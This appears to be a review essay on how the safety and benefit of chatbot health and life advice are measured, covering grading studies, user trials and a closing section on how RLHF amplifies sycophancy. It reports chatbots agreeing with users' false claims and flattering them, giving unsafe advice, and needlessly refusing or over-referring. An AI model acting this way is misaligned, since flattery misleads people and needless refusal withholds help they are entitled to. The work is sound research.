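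Even with these records, researchers would face the problem that people choose which chatbot to use and what to ask it. Companies could help by introducing an update in some randomly chosen regions a few weeks before others and letting independent researchers survey both. Comparing whole regions would also capture some of the influence on people who never used the chatbot but talked to someone who had. The researchers would need to measure how much opinions vary as well as the average, and repeat the survey after the update had reached everyone to see whether any difference had lasted.

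## Whether the safety of advice can be judged from the answers

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health every day, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). To test whether the replies are safe, researchers usually ask a chatbot a list of questions and have doctors grade its answers. This can reveal dangerous advice before anyone follows it. But whether advice does harm also depends on who receives it, what they told the chatbot and how they understood the reply, and graders normally see none of this.

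### Grading an answer

Grading is simplest when each question has one correct answer. Symptom checkers are apps that suggest how urgently someone needs care. Tests of them mostly follow the method of a 2015 study described in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*. Two physicians separately decided what the patient should do in each of 45 written cases, then discussed their disagreements. The researchers counted how often the apps gave the same advice as the physicians.

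A question like "How do I get rid of my headache?" has many acceptable answers, so graders need a rubric, a list of features that make a reply good or bad. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, gave physicians a rubric that separates several faults. A wrong answer contains something false or outdated, such as advice to take antibiotics for a virus. An unsafe answer could harm someone who acted on it, as when one chatbot suggested dabbing diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can damage the eye. An answer that leaves out a warning can be dangerous even if every sentence is true. If an alcoholic asks how to quit drinking, the reply has to mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous.

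The rubric has no separate label for a needless refusal, such as when someone asks how to treat a blister and the chatbot only tells them to see a doctor. Developers can prevent some missing warnings by making the chatbot recommend a professional in every reply, but many of those recommendations will be pointless. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) measured how often 27 models recommended a professional, using 855 mental-health replies from each. The share of replies that did so ranged from 63.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7 per cent for Grok 4.3, and the paper attributes such differences to "house style" rather than to the questions. A higher share is not always safer, because some of the advice was for clinicians, who gain little from being told to consult one.

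Graders can also miss a fault because it isn't in the rubric, and nobody can list every possible piece of bad advice. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, for penalising an unsafe statement only if clinicians listed it in advance for that question.

### Physicians' grades for 888 answers

Draelos and colleagues collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines about general medicine, women's health and children's health. They chose only questions that asked for advice on diagnosis or treatment, because such advice is the most likely to cause harm. In late 2024, they entered each question, with no further details, into the public versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. Fifteen physicians then graded the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians called a reply problematic if it was worse than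 what a board-certified specialist would have written.

By that standard, 21.6 per cent of Claude's replies were problematic, compared with 27.5 per cent of Gemini's, 31.5 per cent of ChatGPT's and 43.2 per cent of Llama's. The physicians rated 5.0 per cent of Claude's replies unsafe, and about 13 per cent of ChatGPT's and Llama's. The chatbots mostly failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable replies to 80 questions and problematic ones to nine, including one about what to do for bleeding in pregnancy.

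The most common fault was failing to ask the questions a doctor would ask first. For example, a parent whose child had swallowed a penny was advised to stay calm, call the paediatrician and watch for symptoms. The physician grading the reply objected that the parent might have mistaken a button battery for a penny, and a swallowed battery can kill. The danger of the reply depends on how often parents make that mistake, which the physician had to guess.

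Draelos and colleagues calculate that if people ask chatbots 43 million medical questions a month, even an unsafe-reply rate of 5 per cent means over 2 million unsafe replies. This estimate of the danger is unreliable because the researchers deliberately chose the riskiest type of question, and the models are now two years old. It also doesn't show that chatbots are less safe than doctors, since nobody graded doctors' replies to the same questions. The researchers expect doctors to do much better because doctors know the patient and can look at the medical record. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

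A study in *BMJ Open* found more faults, with nearly half of the chatbots' replies flawed and 19.6 per cent "highly problematic", the worst of three grades (HealthDay, *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*, 2026). The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), using questions written to push them towards misinformation (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*). Such questions are good for finding weaknesses, but the resulting rate of flawed replies can't be compared with one from ordinary questions.

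Simulated diagnostic cases, such as those in the study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, test whether a system can identify what is wrong with a patient rather than whether its advice is safe. A system could do this very well and still give poor advice about the penny, where the danger lies in something the parent hasn't considered. It could also give safe advice without diagnosing anyone, by sending everyone with sudden chest pain to hospital. A high diagnostic score therefore neither confirms nor refutes the rates Draelos and colleagues found.

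Even within one simulation, models can do well on some measures and badly on others. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees averaged 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialised medical model. But the best models got higher ratings than the experts for expressed empathy and proposed treatments.

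Advisory Board reports a study in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, underestimated more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

### How far graders agree

Only one physician graded each reply in the study by Draelos and colleagues, so the results can't show how often a second would have disagreed. This matters less for comparing the chatbots, because the same physician graded all four replies to a question, and a strict grader would have marked all of them down. But the absolute rates could have been quite different with other physicians.

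When two people grade the same replies, researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two graders each call 10 of 100 replies unsafe and give the same verdict on 92. If they had chosen their 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

(92 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) ≈ 0.56

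Although the two graders agreed on 92 per cent of replies, the second would have passed four of the ten that the first considered unsafe.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) compared autograders with human graders on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The researchers turned 16 published case descriptions into messages and collected replies from four models. Two people then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Kappa between the autograders and these settled answers was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

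The AI judges agreed with the human graders much more on some questions than on others. Gemini agreed perfectly with them on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help. Kappa for the majority vote was only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to check for a referral but not for subtler harms. The human graders had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

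Graders can also agree on scores when the rubric is open to question. Under the psychosis rubric, any practical advice other than a referral is a fault, so a chatbot that replied only "I can't help, please see a doctor" would pass on all seven questions. Challenging a delusion is also a fault, although the clinical guidelines cited in the paper recommend encouraging patients to re-examine their beliefs. This second rule may still be right for chatbots, which lack a therapist's training and relationship with the patient, but high agreement between graders can't show that it is.

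The choice of graders also matters. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) found signs that psychiatrists' experience affected their ratings, but it had too few raters to be sure. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had physicians rate the medical accuracy and potential harm of replies, while lay people rated how easy they were to understand and how trustworthy they seemed. A reply that physicians rate poorly but lay people rate well is especially worrying, because patients are likely to believe it.

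### Advice about everyday life

Unlike medical advice, advice on self-discipline can't be checked against a textbook. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the study compared replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the highest-rated human comment and another popular one. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, personnel management, coaching and counselling, and didn't know who had written each reply.

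Raters judged the AI replies more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person. The AI's lead grew when the researchers asked which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure.

Nobody followed the advice, so these ratings are predictions by people who read it. The researchers did not assess safety, and they excluded posts about self-harm or acute crises. Length and presentation may also explain part of the AI's lead. On 25 of the posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the best human comments averaged 113. In a second experiment, an AI revised both kinds of reply, lengthening the human comments to an average of 317 words. A new group of 49 raters ranked these revised human comments best overall but still expected the revised GPT-4o replies to do more good in the long term.

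### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue in *Safe for Whom?* that a grader who doesn't know the user can't judge whether personal advice is safe. In their example, someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. It suggests slightly smaller portions, exercise several times a week and losing at most one or two pounds a week. It warns against crash diets and eating fewer than 1,200 calories a day, but doesn't mention eating disorders. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but a lonely 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia could take it as encouragement to start restricting food again.

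To test how much this matters, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields invented client profiles of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on debt, illness, isolation and similar problems. An AI judge then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, considering how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same replies once without a profile and once with each client's profile.

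| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Money | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

*Ranges show the average scores of the three models. On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 somewhat unsafe.*

An average can hide this difference. Suppose 80 per cent of a chatbot's users have low vulnerability and its health advice scores 5.3 for them, 15 per cent have medium vulnerability and a score of 4.2, and 5 per cent have high vulnerability and a score of 2.9. The average is 5.0, the same as the score without user profiles, even though the advice is somewhat unsafe for one user in twenty.

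To test whether users could solve the problem by describing their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five personal details to the questions and collected new replies. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the score from a judge who did not see the user's profile. It made little difference whether the details were those professionals considered most important or those users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same.

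There is little reason to trust the exact scores, because the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts. The people who invented the clients also had to describe how unsafe advice could hurt each client, and a judge that reads such a profile may lower the score whatever the reply contains. The researchers could check this by having a specialist write advice for each vulnerable client and asking the judge to rate it. If the specialist's advice also scored 3, the judge would be responding to the client's problems rather than to the quality of the advice. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the scores, since the dieting advice is plainly riskier for the 17-year-old.

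### A model alone and a person using it

A chatbot that would give excellent advice to someone who supplied all the relevant facts can fail with someone who doesn't know what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and participants imagined being the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models.

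| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

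People without a chatbot had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

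Part of the fall in correctly identified conditions, from over 90 per cent to under 35, may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action matters more for safety and doesn't have this scoring problem. The gap was smaller for that choice, partly because the models alone were right only 56.3 per cent of the time.

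Neither exam questions nor simulated users, the usual substitutes for human participants, predicted these results. In some scenarios, a model answered more than 80 per cent of related exam questions correctly while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right. Simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

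*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains the failure by noting that most tests begin after someone has already organized the facts of the case. In a clinic, doctors do this by asking about the patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and there appears to be no published replication with 2026 models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, which would narrow the gap, but higher exam scores can't show whether they ask better questions. The study's participants had no real symptoms. Someone in pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so.

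The result also depends on who uses the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 per cent with an AI's help. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time if the AI's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time if it had one. The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have thought it did because they already believed the advice. Still, graders who reward citations may favour a feature that makes wrong answers more convincing.

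### What a grade can establish

Some advice is dangerous for everyone, and a grader can reject it without knowing anything about the person who asked. One chatbot, for example, suggested shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear. Grading answers can therefore show that a model gives dangerous advice and compare models on the same questions. It is also the quickest way to check an update. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 21.5 per cent of the replies that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate with later models.

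Good test scores alone can't show that a model is safe for the public. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) calls such tests necessary but not sufficient, and attributes the gap between test results and real use to unstated assumptions. One is that users will mention every important symptom. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes relaxing this assumption by starting with a vague complaint and checking whether the model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

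Only tests with people, including those who know little about medicine, can show whether they understand the reply and choose the right action. Even a study like the one by Bean and colleagues records only what participants say they would do in an imaginary situation. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that research on using chatbots to assess symptoms also relies largely on people's stated intentions, rather than on whether they followed the advice or went to a doctor.

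## Whether people follow AI advice and are better off for it

In a British trial of 2,302 adults broadly representative of the population, three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But two to three weeks after the conversation, they felt no better than people who had talked with the same model about a hobby. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at the UK AI Security Institute and reported it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*.

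Participants first chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they slept badly or felt stuck in their job. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation. In eight groups, participants discussed their problem with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three choices: detailed or minimal safety instructions, specific or general advice, and whether the model saw the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, discussed a hobby or interest. About 95 per cent of participants came back for the follow-up.

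### How many followed the advice

In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent of people said at follow-up that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. People in the hobby group could also report following advice because their chatbot made suggestions without being instructed to, about four for every ten exchanges.

Neither percentage measures how far the chatbot changed what people did. Someone who was already going to exercise more would truthfully report following the chatbot's advice to do so. The 16-point difference doesn't measure this influence either, because it compares suggestions about a hobby with suggestions about matters such as a marriage or a bad back. To measure the influence, the researchers would have needed to ask a group that received no advice whether they had done the same things anyway. They also relied on participants' own reports,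 and some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The interval for this difference runs from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The safety instructions and the instruction to be specific made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personalisation could matter more in ordinary use, where a chatbot may remember dozens of earlier conversations.

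Luettgau and colleagues were more concerned that people seemed to follow weighty advice about as often as trivial advice. An autograder scored the main piece of advice in each conversation for how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. Even when the advice scored high, more than 60 per cent of people said they had followed it. People reported following advice most often for moderately severe problems and least often for the most severe ones, where the rate was still 62 per cent. The researchers conclude that developers should build in safeguards rather than rely on users to be careful.

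The evidence that people ignore the stakes is fairly weak, though the safeguards may well be a good idea. The estimated relationship between stakes and advice-following was slightly negative, with an interval that only just included zero, so people may have been somewhat more careful with weightier advice. The autograder also scored only the most important suggestion, while participants reported on the conversation as a whole. Someone told to consider a new career and update their CV may have only updated their CV.

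Younger people, religious people and frequent chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people whom the chatbot had flattered were also more likely to follow it. This could matter outside the trial because AI systems side with the user more often than people do, according to Stanford (2026).

### No lasting gain in well-being

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the trial rules out all but a very small average benefit over chatting about a hobby. People whose chatbot had their personal information did slightly better at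 follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group.

By the follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who had not. This gap probably does not show that the advice worked, because it was larger (0.17) in the hobby group, and a tip about a hobby is unlikely to do more for well-being than help with a serious problem. A more likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both act on suggestions and start to feel better. People who tend to give researchers encouraging answers would produce the same pattern.

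An average could also hide serious harm to a few people. About 6 to 8 per cent of participants in each group got clearly worse on a short questionnaire about depression or anxiety, or crossed the score at which doctors would look more closely. The rates were similar across groups, including the one that talked about hobbies.

The hobby group was an active control, which makes this a demanding test. Every participant talked with a chatbot, and the trial shows that personal advice added nothing lasting to such a conversation. Well-being was roughly back at its starting level in both groups by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting benefit. But the trial had no group that only filled in the questionnaires, so the researchers can't tell how well-being would have changed without a conversation.

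A general well-being score may also not measure what the advice was meant to improve. Someone who negotiates a better salary, or sees a doctor about a mole, is better off even if their mood is the same three weeks later. The trial tested only a single conversation, with a model that was already more than a year old in July 2025. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not study people in crisis or people who rely on a chatbot for months, the groups described in the most worrying news reports.

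### The harm classifier

Participants were bringing real problems, so the researchers trained an autograder to protect them from dangerous advice. It checked each of the chatbot's messages before the participant saw it. If the autograder classified a message as harmful, GPT-4o wrote another.

To train it, the researchers worked with clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors, who wrote rubrics for scoring advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), based on how far it departed from good professional practice. The researchers then used GPT-4 to help generate about 6,700 invented requests with replies at different levels of harm. Two experts graded each reply, and a third settled the grade if the first two differed by more than one level. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to predict the grades.

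The trained model chose the exact level in 70 per cent of test cases. On the simpler task of distinguishing safe replies (level 0 or 1) from harmful ones (level 3 or 4), it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4o without special training.

The 96 per cent comes from an easy test. The researchers left out level 2, where the borderline cases are, and replies on which the experts strongly disagreed. The experts' agreement was low to begin with, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health. The classifier may therefore have learned a standard that many other professionals would not share, especially for mental health.

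After the trial, the researchers read the messages the classifier had flagged and judged that 0.09 per cent of all the chatbot's messages potentially contained harmful advice. They report no similar check of the unflagged messages, so the figure excludes any harmful advice in those. The detailed safety instructions did not reduce the rate, and the researchers concluded that such instructions have limited effect. But only 22 participants' conversations contained a harmful message, so the trial could easily have missed a large difference.

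### From messages to people

A rate of 0.09 per cent means about one message in 1,100. A person who receives many messages has a higher chance of encountering at least one harmful one. If each message carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of receiving no harmful message in a conversation with 11 chatbot messages is 0.9991 multiplied by itself 11 times. The chance of receiving at least one is therefore:

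1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹¹ ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

This is close to the result of the trial, in which 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96 per cent) would have seen at least one harmful message without the classifier. Luettgau and colleagues don't report how many messages the conversations contained, but the two percentages agree if the average was about 11.

| Conversations of 11 chatbot messages | Chance of at least one harmful message |
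|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 63% |

The assumption of independence is probably wrong over a hundred conversations. Someone with an eating disorder who keeps asking about diets runs a higher risk each time than someone who asks about job interviews. If harmful messages cluster like this, fewer people will see one than the table suggests, but those who do will see several. The trial was poorly suited to detecting such clusters, because the classifier replaced each harmful message before the conversation could build on it. The table also doesn't measure how much damage the messages would do, since people may ignore a bad suggestion or notice that it is wrong.

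### Five days of personalised advice

Testing whether people come to rely more on a chatbot that knows them also takes more than one conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. One chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire that every participant had filled in beforehand, and a third was not personalised.

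Personalisation made people slightly more likely to follow advice in the British trial, but here it made them less receptive to advice at first. After the first conversation, people whose chatbot had memory were 0.35 SD less receptive to its advice than people with the ordinary chatbot, and people whose chatbot had their profile were 0.41 SD less receptive. Receptiveness then rose in all three groups, and fastest in the profile group. By the fifth day, that group had closed about half of its gap with the ordinary chatbot group, according to the estimates.

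Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them before they are used to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember. It differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions on how to personalise. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may have made its advice worse or its manner odd. The two studies also measured different things. The British researchers asked whether people had acted on advice about their own problems, while the Google team asked for reactions straight after a conversation on a topic it had assigned.

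Most other outcomes depended on repeated use and not on personalisation. People in all three groups rated the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by, and felt closer to it. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

People who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but people whose chatbot had their profile did not. The researchers think that recalling yesterday's conversation makes a chatbot resemble a human confidant, while drawing on a file of personal data makes it seem more like a machine. That would explain why the results differed between the versions with memory and with the profile, but not why people who used the ordinary chatbot, which remembered nothing, also became less comfortable. Everyone in the study used a chatbot,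 so the researchers can't tell whether using one caused the decline.

Other evidence also suggests that people don't accept whatever a chatbot tells them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants trusted human advisers more than AI, although both were equally persuasive about everyday moral dilemmas. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the same research found that people seldom adopted the AI's advice when the AI gave bad reasons for it. *Tailored to you* did not measure whether the advice it studied improved anyone's relationships.

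### Preparing for a medical appointment

Medical advice is easier to assess, because patients soon see a doctor and hospitals keep records. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) recruited 5,960 American adults through Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had only brief instructions. The other two, which the researchers analysed together, led patients through a fixed series of steps: describing the problem, learning what to expect at the appointment, and listing questions for the doctor.

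After the conversation, 73.8 per cent of people who used the structured version felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0 per cent of those who used the control chatbot. More of them were also confident that they knew what to ask (81.4 against 67.1 per cent). Clinicians who did not know how the study worked reviewed some of the completed conversations. They more often judged the structured ones comprehensive (67.2 against 50.6 per cent) and found no clear difference in safety.

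The analysis includes only 802 of the 5,960 people, because most never started a conversation and the researchers excluded many who did, such as those who had not discussed health. The researchers kept 46 per cent of conversations with the structured versions but only 37 per cent of those with the control chatbot, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike. The structured group included more people who were about to see a specialist. People in the structured group still felt better prepared after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences.

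Feeling prepared improves a patient's health only if the patient raises the right question, the doctor acts on it, and the change in treatment helps. A patient may also arrive confident in a wrong explanation and steer the doctor towards it. In this study, patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient's confidence was a poor guide even to the quality of the preparation.

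The researchers surveyed patients two weeks later to learn what had happened at their appointments, but only 59 people reported having seen a clinician. Among them, 71.7 per cent of the structured group and 69.2 per cent of the control group had raised the topics they had prepared. With only 13 people in the control group, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. Both groups had used a chatbot, so even a larger sample could not have shown whether patients were better off with one than without.

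### Changes in treatment at a Chinese hospital

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared patients who were offered a medical chatbot with patients who were not. Over a month in 2025, they gave a link to the chatbot to a random subset of patients who booked appointments online at a public hospital in Sichuan. They examined the hospital's records of 11,666 visits. Only 17 per cent of the patients who received the link used it.

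The chatbot warned about risks in most of its remarks on medicines, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. In line with this advice, patients who had received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription (from an average of 87 per cent) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from an average of 23 per cent). These changes were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Unlike the British trial, this study did not rely on patients' own accounts of what they had done.

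If the link affected only the patients who used it, prescriptions among users fell by 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. That is surprisingly large, since most of the conversations seem to have been a single question and answer. The hospital also sent everyone with a link a message encouraging them to use it, which may have influenced some patients who never did. The 4.6-point figure is safer to use because it doesn't assume that the link affected only its users.

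The records can't show whether patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed. Slightly fewer patients with a link returned to the hospital within two weeks (a difference of 1.2 percentage points that could be due to chance), which could mean that they had recovered or that they had gone elsewhere. In a survey that only 13 per cent of patients answered, those with a link were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the overall benefit.

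A chatbot deployed by a clinic may do better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients in which a chatbot took the patient's history and prepared a report for the specialist. Chen and colleagues write that the chatbot shortened consultations and improved coordination and patients' satisfaction. These improvements in the delivery of care don't show that patients recovered better.

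### A trial that could show a benefit

To test whether chatbot advice leaves people better off, researchers would recruit people who have a real problem and have not yet decided what to do about it. They would randomly assign half to use a chatbot and the other half to use whatever they normally would, as Bean and colleagues did with fictional symptoms. The researchers would also record who in the second group used a chatbot anyway. Months later, they would check outcomes that matter for the problem. For a medical problem, these could include whether patients had received the right diagnosis, how long treatment took to begin, and whether they had recovered. As much of this information as possible should come from medical records or from doctors who did not know which group a patient was in.

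Such a trial would have to be large, especially if few people used the chatbot. Suppose half of the patients with some complaint recover within three months, and using a chatbot raises this to 55 per cent. If everyone offered the chatbot used it, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only 17 per cent used it, as in Sichuan, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.85 percentage points, and each group would need about 54,000 people. Researchers could make the trial much smaller by recruiting people who already want to use a chatbot and giving it to a random half of them, but the result would apply only to people like them.

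To assess whether career advice helped, researchers could check people's pay and employment a year later. Relationship advice is harder to assess because a person may be happier after following advice that made their partner miserable. Researchers would therefore also have to ask the partner.

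## Whether the answers people like are good for them

People's ratings of a chatbot's replies are often useful for training it, because most people can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one. These ratings are less reliable when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly and would rather hear that they didn't.

### From ratings to agreement

In the usual method for training a chatbot on human preferences, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second AI system, the preference model, learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will like. The chatbot then writes replies to new messages, and the preference model scores them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, without anyone checking whether they leave the person who asked better off.

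Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this process, technically called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

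Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds. Before this training, the chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user 70 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correction in 60 of 100 comparisons. If all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections get another, the preference model scores agreement higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. The training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β.

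| Training pressure (β) | Chatbot agrees if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Chatbot agrees if 60% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

The effect is smaller if the chatbot was nearly certain of the facts. A chatbot that agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first would agree 7 per cent of the time after the strongest training in the table.

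The raters in this example may choose agreement because it seems polite or supportive, even if they don't believe that antibiotics cure colds. If so, they will reward agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, so a training set that covers both sides evenly would not remove the problem.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had rated for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. In a separate test, people usually preferred a well-explained correction to a convincing reply that agreed with a misconception, though less reliably when the misconception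 was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available preference models on questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that did not. When the researchers had a chatbot draft several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, as the 2023 study also found.

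Many measurements count all agreement as sycophancy, although a reply should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, separated sycophancy from warranted agreement. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

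On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on replies. In a collection of ratings from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge.

Developers can also have an AI system rate replies against written criteria, which Shapira and colleagues see as a possible way to avoid human bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the criteria can reintroduce the bias. The researchers picked 20 desirable values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the criteria. The criteria for social harmony favoured replies that avoided "contentious corrections" even when the user had the facts wrong.

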